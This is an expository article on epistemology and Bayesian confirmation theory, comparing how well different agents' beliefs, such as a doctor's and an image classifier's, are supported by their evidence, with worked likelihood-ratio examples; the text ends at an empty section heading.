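# Comparing the evidential support for beliefs held by different agents

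## What it means for one belief to be better supported than another

Evidential support is the relation between a body of evidence and a claim that makes the claim more or less reasonable to believe. Philosophers study it in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and reasonable belief, and logicians and statisticians have described it mathematically. Most of this work is about what it is reasonable for a single thinker to believe. A juror who hears two expert witnesses, or a patient with two diagnoses, instead needs to compare two agents' beliefs on the same matter and work out which has better evidence behind it. An agent here is anything to which we ascribe beliefs, such as a person, a committee, or a learned system (a program whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand).

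### A doctor and a classifier

A scan shows a tumour in a patient's liver. The doctor has read the scan, taken the patient's history and felt the abdomen, and she thinks the tumour is probably malignant, putting the chance at 75 per cent. An image classifier trained on a million scans receives only this scan of the patient. It outputs 43 per cent, which we may treat as its degree of belief, so it leans slightly against malignancy. Asking which of them is "better" combines several questions that can have different answers.

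A biopsy will show whose belief is true, but not whose was better supported, because evidence can mislead. If the biopsy finds the tumour benign, the classifier was nearer the truth but may still have had the worse evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) describes the common view that a thinker who follows misleading evidence is mistaken but not unreasonable.

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The doctor's credence in malignancy is 0.75 and the classifier's credence in the opposite is 0.57, so the doctor is more confident. This difference is a fact about the two agents and is little evidence about the liver, since a reckless doctor with the same findings might have reached 0.99.

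One agent's belief is better supported than another's if the first agent's evidence supports it more, however confident either agent is. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that the justified attitude to a claim is the one that fits the evidence, whatever attitude a person actually has. Their example is the claim that the number of ducks in existence is even. Our evidence makes odd and even equally likely, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment. Someone who feels certain that the number is even therefore has no more support than someone certain that it is odd.

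Comparing how well two agents responded to their evidence is different from comparing how good that evidence is. Suppose the doctor's findings favour malignancy, but she believes the tumour is malignant because her last patient's was, and that case still troubles her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* distinguishes *propositional* justification, which she has because her evidence supports the claim, from *doxastic* justification, which she lacks because her belief is not based on that evidence. Conversely, a classifier might use all the information in a single scan and still have very little evidence.

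A comparison of support answers the question about evidence and claim. It can inform the other three, but it cannot replace them.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Evidence for or against a claim is, roughly, any information relevant to whether the claim is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that only an agent's own information bears on what that agent is justified in believing. What the doctor felt with her fingers therefore doesn't support the classifier's belief until someone enters it as data. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists sense data, known propositions and current mental states among the candidates. If evidence consists of mental states, a classifier has evidence only if it has a mind. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, gives a wider list that includes facts and objects, and allows that robots, "perhaps",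 also navigate by evidence. The arithmetic requires only a statement of what the agent found, which is less than any of these theories requires.

An agent's credence in a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account is the *prior*, and the credence afterwards is the *posterior*. The *likelihood ratio* links them. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Writing H for the claim and E for the evidence, Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the relation in terms of odds:

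P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The more familiar form of the rule also requires P(E), the probability of the evidence whether or not H is true, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says is especially hard to estimate. Dividing the rule for H by the rule for not-H cancels P(E).

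Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a test that comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so prior odds of 1 : 4 become posterior odds of 3 : 4. This more than doubles the probability of sickness, from 20 per cent to 3 / (3 + 4), or about 43 per cent, but the patient is still more likely to be well than sick.

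If "sick" means "has a malignant tumour" and the positive test is the appearance of the scan, the same calculation gives the classifier's 43 per cent. Suppose the doctor has the same prior and the same scan, but has also examined the patient. If her findings are four times as probable with a malignant tumour as with a benign one, her odds rise from 3 : 4 to 12 : 4, a probability of 75 per cent. Neither agent has made a mistake; they disagree because only the doctor has the evidence from the examination.

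However, the second multiplication assumes that the scan and the examination are independent once we fix whether the tumour is malignant. If she felt only the swelling that the scan had already shown, she has counted one fact twice and her 75 per cent is too high.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Arbital recommends thinking of strength of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 2, the scan adds about 1.6 and the examination adds exactly 2. The statistician I. J. Good called this logarithm the "weight of evidence", a phrase Charles Sanders Peirce had already used in 1878, according to the encyclopedia article *Bayes' theorem*.

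The literature also uses "weight" in two other senses. For the economist John Maynard Keynes, the weight of evidence is how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points. Philosophers who write about reasons use the weight of a single reason to mean how far it favours a belief. A neutral examination shows how Good's sense differs from Keynes's. Findings that are equally probable either way have a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so they have no weight in Good's sense and favour neither belief. But the doctor now has more evidence, so the weight in Keynes's sense has increased. From here on, "weight of evidence" has Keynes's meaning, and the *strength* of a single reason is how far it favours a belief.

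### Same claim or different claims

Two agents' evidence may bear on one claim. Let D be everything the doctor has and C everything the classifier has. Then P(H | D) is 0.75 and P(H | C) is 0.43, and the doctor's evidence supports malignancy more than the classifier's does. (Whether "supports more" should mean the higher posterior, as here, or the larger push away from the prior is a dispute about rival measures of support.)

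One can also ask how well each agent's evidence supports that agent's own belief. The doctor's belief still has a probability of 0.75. The classifier leans towards "benign", and because the probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to 1, its belief has a probability of 0.57. The doctor's belief is therefore better supported. The comparison is fair because both beliefs answer the same yes-or-no question.

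Beliefs in unrelated claims are harder to rank usefully. If one claim follows from another, it is at least as probable as the other on any given evidence; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from the axioms of probability. Suppose one radiologist reports only "abnormal liver" and another names the exact type of cancer from the same scan. The first report is at least as probable as the second, and nearly always more probable. Ranking beliefs by probability alone therefore favors agents who make less specific claims. Comparisons between agents are most informative when they hold the claim fixed or compare it with its denial.

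### Is "better justified" a coherent comparison?

Epistemologists speak more often of *justification* than of support. Justification is the status a belief must have to count as knowledge. Some philosophers doubt that a sentence like "The doctor's belief is better justified than the classifier's" can be literally true, though it seems natural to say.

The evidence that justification has degrees comes from ordinary speech. Linguists call an adjective gradable if it can be used in comparisons, in questions that begin with "how", and with modifiers such as "completely". Logins, in *The Paradox of Graded Justification*, reports that "justified" passed all three tests when he and John Hawthorne applied them. Their examples include a red card in a football match that was "as justified as" the foul was brainless, the question of how justified some fans' fears were, and an analyst who called certain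 concerns completely justified. None of these examples is about a belief, but philosophers find it natural to compare beliefs in the same way.

Passing the tests does not settle what kind of scale, if any, "justified" has. "Tall" is a relative adjective, because we have to compare a child with some class of people to say whether she is tall. "Empty" is absolute, because we only have to look inside a box to say whether it is empty. "Justified" resembles "empty" in several respects. We say "completely empty" and "completely justified", but never "completely tall". "She is tall but could be taller" sounds normal, while "he is justified but could be more justified" sounds a little off. People also often say that they are twice as confident of one thing as of another, but hardly ever that they are twice as justified. This would be odd if "more justified" simply meant "more probable on the evidence".

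Logins later turned the likeness to "empty" into an argument that justification has no degrees at all. He sets out three claims, each plausible and together inconsistent:

1. Justification is an absolute property, as being empty or flat is.
2. Justification comes in degrees.
3. Absolute properties do not come in degrees.

The case for the first claim starts from many philosophers' view that a justified belief is one that is permitted or that complies with a norm. Permission is all or nothing. If I may park on either side of the street, I am not more permitted to park on the left. Logins argues that justification is also all or nothing in theories that define it by competence or by sufficient reasons, since one set of sufficient reasons cannot be more sufficient than another. He concludes that anyone who rejects the first claim will struggle to explain how justification can be normative.

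The third claim is the weakest. The linguists Chris Kennedy and Louise McNally treat absolute adjectives as gradable, on scales that have an endpoint, so a dry towel is at the top of the scale of dryness. Logins prefers the semantics of Heather Burnett, on which "John is taller than Mary" is true if John counts as tall and Mary does not relative to some group. Absolute adjectives don't depend on such groups, so for Burnett "emptier" is loose talk, like saying that France is more hexagonal than Poland. "Wet" is a problem for this view. Any moisture at all makes a shirt wet, so the word is absolute, yet a shirt with five more drops on it is wetter, and saying so is not loose talk. Logins admits that the objection is serious. He answers partly by restating the puzzle for those uses of "justified" that resemble "empty", and partly with a tentative account of "wetter" as loose talk after all.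 These answers give little support to a conclusion about every comparison of justification.

Still, he gives up the second claim, since on his view no belief is, strictly speaking, ever more justified than another. He thinks people instead compare how close beliefs come to being justified, with some other quantity in mind, such as the probability of the claim or the reliability of the process that produced the belief. He takes the many different scales of justification that epistemologists have proposed as support for his view, since one would expect such variety if each were improvising.

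In *Belief, Rational and Justified*, Siscoe reads the language the opposite way, using a case in which two agents believe the same claim. Frank attends a basketball game and sees from the final score that a team won 88 to 70. Joe hears from a co-worker that the team won. Both are justified in believing it, but Siscoe judges that Frank is more justified than Joe, though not more rational. "Justified" would then work like "tall", since two people can both meet the threshold while one exceeds it by more.

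Siscoe supports this with a survey of twenty-one English speakers. Respondents read about two men who hoped to grow hundred-foot trees, one with a 40 per cent chance of success and the other with 20 per cent, and said which of them they would point to as "the one who is justified" in believing that his tree would reach that height. Most chose the first. This is poor evidence, because on the numbers given neither man ought to believe that his tree will grow that tall, and the question presupposes that one of them is justified. Philosophers who favour the absolute reading have since repeated the test with a larger sample and could not reproduce the result. The basketball case is more persuasive, though it depends on how reliable the co-worker is, which Siscoe leaves out.

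A further doubt about the first claim comes from Bradley's *Context-sensitive epistemic justification*, which argues that "justification", like other normative terms, has hidden parameters fixed by conversational context. Logins relies on justification not varying with context, so if Bradley is right, Logins must at least restate the claim. He need not abandon it, because even if context selects the standard a belief has to meet, meeting that standard could still be a yes-or-no matter.

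This dispute matters less for comparing agents than one might fear, because support can have degrees even if justification has none. Similarly, a child either meets a fairground's height requirement or does not, even though height varies by degree. Logins considers an objection of this kind and replies that the noun "justification" refers only to being justified, much as "redness" refers to being red. That may be right about the noun, but evidential support is a different relation with its own scale. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, defines the probability of A given B as the degree to which B supports A, a relation between propositions that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. Support is greatest when B entails A. As a first approximation, someone whose evidence is B ought to be confident in A to the degree that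 B supports it. James Hawthorne (2005), in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support*, also distinguishes degrees of belief from degrees of support and argues that Bayesians need both. Logins himself accepts that some propositions are literally more probable than others.

The doctor's and the classifier's beliefs can differ in support without differing in justification. On one standard account described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a justified belief needs evidence that makes it more likely true than not. The doctor's belief, at 0.75, and the opinion that the tumour is benign, at 0.57, both meet that threshold. If Logins is right, neither is more justified than the other, but the doctor's is better supported. Some philosophers think a conversation with more demanding standards can raise the threshold. If it rose to 0.7, only the doctor's belief would meet it, even with no new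 evidence about the liver.

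## Which evidence an agent has, and why all of it counts

Most agents have several pieces of evidence on a question, and comparing only one piece from each can give the wrong answer. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, both start from even odds that a patient has a tumour. Ana has a scan with a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a tumour. She also has a biopsy with a ratio of 1/20, so its result is twenty times as probable without a tumour as with one. Ben has only a scan from another machine, with a ratio of 4.

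On the scans alone, the probability of a tumour is 6/7, or about 0.86, for Ana and 4/5, or 0.80, for Ben, so belief in a tumour looks better supported for Ana. If we include her biopsy and again treat the two findings as independent, her odds become 6 × 1/20 = 0.3 and the probability falls to 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Ben's probability is still 0.80, so on all the evidence each doctor has, belief in a tumour is much better supported for him. Using only Ana's biopsy would also mislead, because it would give her a probability of 1/21, or about 0.05. If she follows all her evidence, she will believe that there is no tumour, and that belief, at about 0.77, has nearly as much support as Ben's belief that there is one.

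### The requirement of total evidence

If Ana ignored her biopsy, she would break what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence. Inductive logic is the theory of how far evidence supports claims it does not entail, and Carnap held that anyone who applies it to an actual situation must start from all the evidence available. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, used a medical case to show what goes wrong when someone leaves evidence out. John Jones has a streptococcus infection and receives penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones seems almost certain to recover.

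Hempel then constructs a second class of cases, which contains the rare infections that penicillin fails to clear up quickly, together with any infection in a patient who has exactly Jones's age, height, weight, blood pressure and so on. Hardly anyone shares all those measurements, so penicillin fails to work quickly in almost every case in the class. Jones's case belongs to the class, so by the same reasoning he seems almost certain not to recover quickly.

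Both arguments have true premises. They do not strictly contradict each other, because a high probability is a relation between a claim and a body of evidence, and the two arguments use different evidence. Jones's doctor still has to decide which argument to rely on. A single consistent body of evidence cannot make both recovery and non-recovery highly probable, so at least one of the arguments leaves out relevant evidence and fails the requirement.

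An agent can meet the requirement of total evidence without listing everything she knows. Hempel allows a smaller body of evidence E1 to stand in for the total if the remainder E2 doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis H, that is, if P(H | E1 and E2) = P(H | E1). Ana may therefore leave out the colour of the patient's car, which doesn't affect the probability of her diagnosis, but she has to include the biopsy result, which does.

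Hempel treats the requirement as a maxim for applying inductive logic, not as part of the logic itself. Ana's scan supports a tumour to degree 0.86 whatever other evidence she has, but she would be mistaken to adopt 0.86 as her credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* likewise places the requirement in Carnap's methodology. Carnap also built the restriction into his account of what a probability means. On that account, a value of 3/5 on some evidence is the reasonable degree of belief for a person who has that evidence "but no other relevant knowledge".

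Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, distrusted the requirement for two reasons. First, deductive logic has no such rule, so a new principle seems to appear as soon as reasoning becomes uncertain. Second, people forecast the weather, climb stairs and catch balls without listing their evidence. Hempel had already answered the first worry by showing that deductive arguments meet the requirement automatically. If premises entail a conclusion, its probability given those premises is 1, and it stays at 1 whatever else we add.

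The practical worry, that an agent may be unable to state all her evidence, is harder to dismiss. Suppes remarks that if we knew Jones personally, we might find it impossible to list everything we know that bears on how long he will live. A doctor who has known her patient for twenty years might have the same difficulty. This makes her total evidence hard to compare with anyone else's, but it gives her no reason to set part of it aside.

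If an agent is already certain of a fact F, the probability axioms make P(H) equal to P(H | F), so her credence in H takes F into account whether she intends it or not. A Bayesian might therefore think the requirement to use all of one's evidence too obvious to need stating. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, finds the axioms insufficient for real people, who estimate a probability from the few relevant facts they recall. Someone who consults one weather forecast and forgets that another disagreed has broken the requirement without noticing any incoherence.

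### Why more evidence is better: Good's theorem

Ana's two figures, 0.86 given the scan and 0.23 given all her evidence, are each correct for the evidence they rest on, so it takes an argument to show why she should prefer the second. A. J. Ayer made this point in 1957 against philosophers who regard probability as a logical relation between statements. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and much else about the race. Any bettor would prefer to use the second, but logic alone doesn't justify the preference.

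The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a short proof that looking at free evidence before choosing never has a lower expected value than choosing without it. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved the result in 1954.

Suppose, for example, that an agent must guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Her credence in "yes" is 0.6, so her best guess is "yes" and she expects to be right with probability 0.6. Before guessing, she can take a free test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right.

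- The test reads "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Her credence in "yes" then rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86.
- The test reads "no" with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Her credence in "no" then rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73.

In both cases her best guess is the answer the test gives, so her expected rate of right guesses is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. The test turns a right guess into a wrong one with probability 0.12 and corrects a wrong guess with probability 0.32, and the difference is the gain of 0.20. If she had started at 0.9, a "no" would only have lowered her credence in "yes" to about 0.69. She would have guessed "yes" whatever the result, so the test would have left her expected rate at 0.9.

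The general proof has the same structure. Let the agent choose among acts j, let u(j, i) be the value of act j if hypothesis Hi is true, and let Ek be the possible results of an observation. Define

f(j, k) = Σi P(Hi) × P(Ek | Hi) × u(j, i),

which is the contribution that result k makes to the expected value of act j. An agent who does not look has to settle on one act for every result, so the best she can get is the largest total that any single act achieves. If she looks, she can choose the best act for each result separately. Hence

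Σk maxj f(j, k) ≥ maxj Σk f(j, k),

and the two sides are equal only when some single act is best whatever the result.

This shows that gathering new evidence is worthwhile, whereas Carnap's requirement concerns evidence already in hand. To apply the theorem to existing evidence, Good treated that evidence as a record and consulting it as an observation like any other. By the theorem, an agent should then consult the whole record if doing so uses no resources. The result also covers more than practical choices because, as Schurz points out, an act can be a prediction and its value a score for accuracy, as in the guessing case.

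The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that the agent expects to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected value, and that the observation matters only through what it indicates about the hypotheses, without changing what the acts are worth. Good's version also assumes that she learns the result with certainty, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the proof to uncertain evidence. The agent must also have precise credences. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele 2016) shows that the theorem fails on plausible decision rules for agents whose credences are imprecise.

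Some philosophers think these assumptions fail often enough to matter. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. Knowing would ruin the novel, so she reasonably prefers to choose without finding out. In another of his cases, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes. She put $1 in the black box if she expected the chooser to look out of the window, and $2 in the white box if she did not. The chooser thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he does not look, he will take the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If he looks, he will become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which by his present credences has an expected payoff of 50 cents. So he should not look if he judges acts by what they cause.

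Schurz counts the novel's spoiled suspense as a cost of the information, which is fair but relies on a broad sense of "free" information. He excludes choices that a predictor has foreseen, because he thinks advice on how to decide presupposes that the agent's choice is free. In *Don't Look Now*, however, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. None of this gives Ana an excuse not to read a biopsy result in her own files, since reading it spoils nothing and the state of the patient's liver doesn't depend on anyone's prediction of her choice.

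Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem only compares the same agent with and without some evidence, judged by her own credences. It does not rank Ana above Ben. Ana doesn't have all of Ben's evidence plus more, because her evidence does not include his scan.

### What it takes to have evidence

Carnap's requirement concerns the "available" evidence, and the encyclopedia's account of it mentions evidence available to a scientist "or her scientific community". The difference between an individual's evidence and her community's matters when comparing agents. If each doctor had all the evidence in their hospital's files, Ana and Ben would have the same evidence and there would be nothing to compare. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which evidence an agent has, since it only describes how to respond to evidence one already has. Dunn (2010) therefore argues in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having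 Evidence* that Bayesians need a separate account of having evidence, and offers one that appeals only to reliability.

Even if an agent's evidence consists entirely of her own mental states, we still have to ask which mental states count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who believes, with good reason, that most television newscasters are reliable. Fifteen years ago he heard trustworthy testimony that one newscaster, Mick Stuppagin, is nearly always wrong. The testimony is still in his long-term memory, but he cannot recall it, and when someone asks about Mick, he concludes that Mick is reliable.

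If his evidence includes everything he has stored, his total evidence counts against that conclusion and he is not justified, even if he is blameless. If it includes only what he can easily bring to mind, he is justified. A stricter account counts only what he has in mind at the moment. But most people are justified in believing that George Washington was the first American president as soon as they think of it, without recalling any grounds, and this is hard to explain on the strict account. A requirement to use all one's evidence is also easier to follow if "all" means what one can retrieve. Counting what someone can easily bring to mind therefore seems the most useful account for comparing people, though "easily" is vague and what counts as easy will vary with how long someone has to think.

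### A person and a deceived duplicate

Which evidence an agent has also depends on what evidence is. On some views, it consists of her experiences, beliefs and apparent memories, or of how things seem to her. Timothy Williamson holds instead that an agent's evidence is exactly what she knows, a thesis usually written E = K.

The views differ on deceived duplicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes Agnes, who knows that she has limbs, and a brain in a vat whose experiences match hers in every detail. The brain also believes, falsely, that it has limbs. If evidence consists of experiences and the like, the two have the same evidence and their beliefs are equally supported. On Williamson's view, Agnes's evidence includes the fact that she has limbs, so the probability of her belief on her evidence is 1. The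 brain does not know that it has limbs, so it has less evidence than Agnes and its belief is less well supported.

The main argument that Agnes and the brain have the same evidence is that the brain seems just as justified as she is, since it has made no mistake in reasoning and could not have done better. Littlejohn, in *Reasons and Theoretical Rationality*, sets out another argument, which starts from cases of error. When an agent is deceived, her reason for believing cannot be a fact about the world, because there is no such fact, so it must be a state of her mind. An undeceived agent has the same reason as her deceived duplicate, so her reason must also be a state of her mind.

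Littlejohn answers that we can deny either that the two reasons are the same or that the deceived agent believes for a reason at all, even though something explains why she believes. He also thinks that ordinary reasons are usually facts. When a driver pulls over because the engine is overheating, her reason is a fact about the engine, not about her. Evidence also works partly by ruling out possibilities that are inconsistent with it. An itch or an act of believing can't be inconsistent with anything, though what we believe can be.

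Defenders of E = K have to explain why the brain seems just as justified. They often reply that the brain has an excuse for its beliefs, not a justification. Similarly, someone who strikes a stranger because he mistakes a friendly gesture for an attack may be blameless, even though he was not defending himself. This reply is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks "blameless" is too weak a word for a thinker who has handled everything in its mind perfectly.

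Fratantonio and McGlynn, in *Reassessing the Case Against Evidential Externalism*, note an intermediate position. Evidence could consist of truths and still be the same for duplicates, if all those truths were about the agent's own mind. But then our evidence about the Roman Empire would consist of facts about our present mental lives, which is hard to accept. Other views allow false evidence. In *The Epistemology of Rational Candy*, an interview in 3:16 AM, a philosopher gives an example in which Lucas hands Tomás a marble that looks exactly like candy. On the philosopher's view, which he calls Experientialism, evidence comes from the content of experience, so Tomás's evidence can include the falsehood that he is holding candy, and it is rational for him to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for evidence of this kind. An agent's evidence might be inconsistent,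 and ordinary updating treats evidence as certain, which is odd for something the agent realises may be false.

The dispute also arises in cases without demons. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, receive identical biopsy reports. Ana's is genuine, while Ben's is a forgery whose invented result happens to match hers. If evidence is how things seem, both doctors have gained the same evidence, but on Williamson's view only Ana has gained a biopsy result. A patient who learns about the forgery will rely on Ana, but this does not decide between the theories, because the patient now has evidence that neither doctor had.

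E = K also has an awkward consequence when two people know the same thing. Frank, who saw the final score of a basketball game, seemed better justified in believing that the team won than Joe, who heard it from a co-worker. But if both know that the team won, that fact is part of each man's evidence, so its probability is 1 for both. A defender of E = K who wants to rank Frank above Joe must therefore use something other than the probability of the claim on their total evidence, such as how much support each would still have for it if he lost this knowledge.

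### Evidence the agent has forgotten

People forget most of the evidence they acquire but keep many of the beliefs they based on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Alvin Goldman's example of Sally, who believes that broccoli is healthy but cannot remember where she learned it. In one version she read it in a reputable source and in the other in a clearly disreputable one, but her present state of mind is the same in both.

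Goldman holds that only the Sally who used the good source is justified. He argues that an irresponsibly formed belief should not become justified merely because the believer forgets its source. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, reply that the other Sally may be justified too. On their view, when either Sally recalls that broccoli is healthy, the recollection has a conscious quality that is itself evidence, so the two beliefs are equally well supported.

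That reply explains how people can be justified in remembering things whose source they have forgotten. Its drawback is that a claim from a horoscope and one from a chemistry textbook will have equal support if they feel equally familiar and nothing else in memory counts against either. Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), is similarly permissive for a different reason. He argues that keeping track of the grounds for every belief would clutter a finite mind, so a person may keep a belief until she has positive reason to think her original grounds were bad. This permits both Sallys to keep their belief. It does not show that the two beliefs have equal support, since a policy can be sensible for limited minds even when it preserves some badly supported beliefs.

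E = K can agree with Goldman without looking back at Sally's reading. If the Sally with the good source still knows that broccoli is healthy, that fact is part of her present evidence. The other Sally never knew it, so it is not part of hers. Forgetting also causes trouble for the formal theory. An agent who updates in the ordinary way gives each piece of evidence probability 1 and never lowers it again, so she cannot lose evidence at all, and Dunn amends the rule to allow for it. (A learned system that no longer has access to the data engineers trained it on raises the same problem.)

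### Evidence the agent should have gathered

Richard Feldman describes a professor on his way to the cinema with his wife. Yesterday's newspaper listed the starting time as 8:00, and films usually start at the same time each day, so he believes tonight's showing will too. He is holding today's paper but does not look at it. The film starts at 7:30, as listed in today's paper, and his wife tells him that his belief was not justified.

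Feldman sides with the professor. He argues that a theory of justification should tell us what a person ought to believe now, given his actual situation, and on the way to the cinema all the professor's evidence pointed to 8:00. Whether the professor ought to have looked for more evidence is a different question. The opposing view is that easily available evidence can undermine a belief even if the believer never looks at it. Simion's *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators* (2024) defines evidence for a claim as facts that the agent is in a position to know and that raise the claim's probability for her. On this definition, the listing in the professor's hand is plausibly evidence for 7:30, which would make his wife right. Simion aims partly to explain what is wrong with people who resist evidence, since on Feldman's account a person might keep a belief well supported simply by never opening the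 newspaper.

The choice between Feldman's view and Simion's can reverse a comparison. Suppose Ben has an unopened biopsy report on his desk, and its result, like Ana's, has a likelihood ratio of 1/20. On Feldman's view the report doesn't count, so the probability of a tumour is 0.80 on Ben's evidence and 0.23 on Ana's. On Simion's view it does count, so Ben's odds become 4 × 1/20 = 0.2 and his probability is 1/6, or about 0.17. Belief in a tumour is then slightly better supported for Ana than for Ben.

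Feldman's answer is easier to apply when comparing support. Ben cannot adjust his credence to the envelope's contents until he opens it, and it is hard to say whether being "in a position to know" would stop at his desk, at a colleague's desk or at the hospital archive. Feldman's answer does not excuse Ben. Reading the report takes no real effort, and by Good's theorem he should expect to decide at least as well after reading it. We can say that Ben's belief has the full support of his scan and also that he was negligent to leave the envelope sealed.

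## Measuring how strongly evidence supports a belief

The question of how strongly an agent's evidence supports a belief is ambiguous. *Absolute* support is how probable a claim is on the agent's total evidence. *Incremental* support is how much a piece of evidence raises the claim's probability. Carnap found the same ambiguity in the verb "to confirm", which can mean making a claim firm or making it firmer. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) quotes Carnap's view that people more often mean "making firmer".

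Evidence can give one kind of support without the other. The liver scan raised the probability of a malignant tumour from 20 to 43 per cent, so it supported malignancy incrementally, although the tumour was still more likely to be benign. Conversely, suppose a patient has a 95 per cent chance of being healthy and a blood test lowers this to 90 per cent. The belief that she is healthy still has strong absolute support, but the blood test counts against it.

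The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a legal case in which confusing high probability with increased probability would be a serious mistake. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse to confirm the father's guilt. If the child reports no abuse, the psychiatrist also takes that to confirm his guilt, on the theory that violence prompted the denial. If "confirm" means that guilt is more probable than not, both conclusions could be right, since guilt might be probable whatever the child says. But the two answers cannot both raise the probability of guilt, because the probability before the child answers is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible answer, and an average cannot be lower than all the values it averages.

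The same evidence can incrementally support incompatible beliefs held by two agents. Suppose antibiotics fail to cure an infection, and one doctor suspects one virus while her colleague suspects another. The failure makes a bacterial cause less likely, so it can raise the probability of both diagnoses, even though at most one can be more probable than not.

### Difference, ratio and likelihood ratio

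There are several ways to measure incremental support. The simplest subtracts the probability of the claim H before the evidence E from its probability afterwards. We could also divide the later probability by the earlier one, or take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

- Difference: D = P(H | E) − P(H)
- Ratio: R = P(H | E) / P(H)
- Log-likelihood ratio: L = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

We can calculate all of these measures from an agent's credences before and after receiving the evidence, because the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. Suppose doctors A, B and C assess the same patient for the same disease, but start from different credences and receive different test results. The table gives likelihood ratios rather than their logarithms, which would be in the same order.

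| Doctor | Before | After | Difference | Ratio | Odds before | Odds after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 20 | 1/99 | 1/4 | 24.75 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 9 | 99 | 11 |
| Order | | C, A, B | A, B, C | B, A, C | | | B, C, A |

Final probability and the three measures of incremental support give four different rankings of the doctors. Each doctor comes first in at least one ranking and last in at least one.

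Alan Turing, who used likelihood ratios to break codes in the Second World War, measured them in decibans, which are ten times their base-10 logarithm. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good judges that one deciban is about the smallest difference in the strength of evidence that a person can perceive. A's result is worth 9.5 decibans, C's 10.4 and B's 13.9, so A and C are practically equal on this measure.

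The orders differ only because the doctors began with different credences. If two agents start from the same credence, all three measures rank them by their final probabilities. We therefore did not need to choose a measure to compare the doctor with the classifier, since both started at 20 per cent, or Ana with Ben, since both started at even odds.

Suppose all three doctors had received A's result, with its likelihood ratio of 9. A would move from 0.50 to 0.90 as before, B from 0.01 to about 0.08, and C from 0.90 to about 0.99. The difference between the new and old credences would be 0.40 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.09 for C, and the ratio of new to old would be 1.8, 8.3 and 1.1. Both measures therefore depend on the agent's prior credence as well as the strength of the evidence.

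### Arguments that depend on the measure

Philosophers have often argued about confirmation without saying how they measure it. In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, Fitelson (1999) showed that many of their arguments hold on some measures but fail on others.

One such argument concerns irrelevant additions to a hypothesis. The scan supports the claim that the tumour is malignant. The problem is whether it gives equal support to the longer claim that the tumour is malignant *and* a coin tossed in another room landed heads. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) discuss a Bayesian solution, on which the longer claim gets less support. This is true on the difference measure, because the scan adds 0.23 to the probability of malignancy but only 0.11 to that of the longer claim, which rises from 0.10 to 0.21. It is also true on the likelihood ratio,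 which is 3 for malignancy and about 2.5 for the longer claim. But the ratio measure is 2.14 for both, because adding the coin toss halves the probability both before and after the scan. Anyone who measures support by the ratio therefore needs another solution.

Brössel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, considered more measures than Fitelson had and found that there is no measure on which all the important arguments succeed. Choosing a measure therefore means either giving up some argument that philosophers have found persuasive or accepting that different arguments concern different kinds of support.

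### The case for the likelihood ratio

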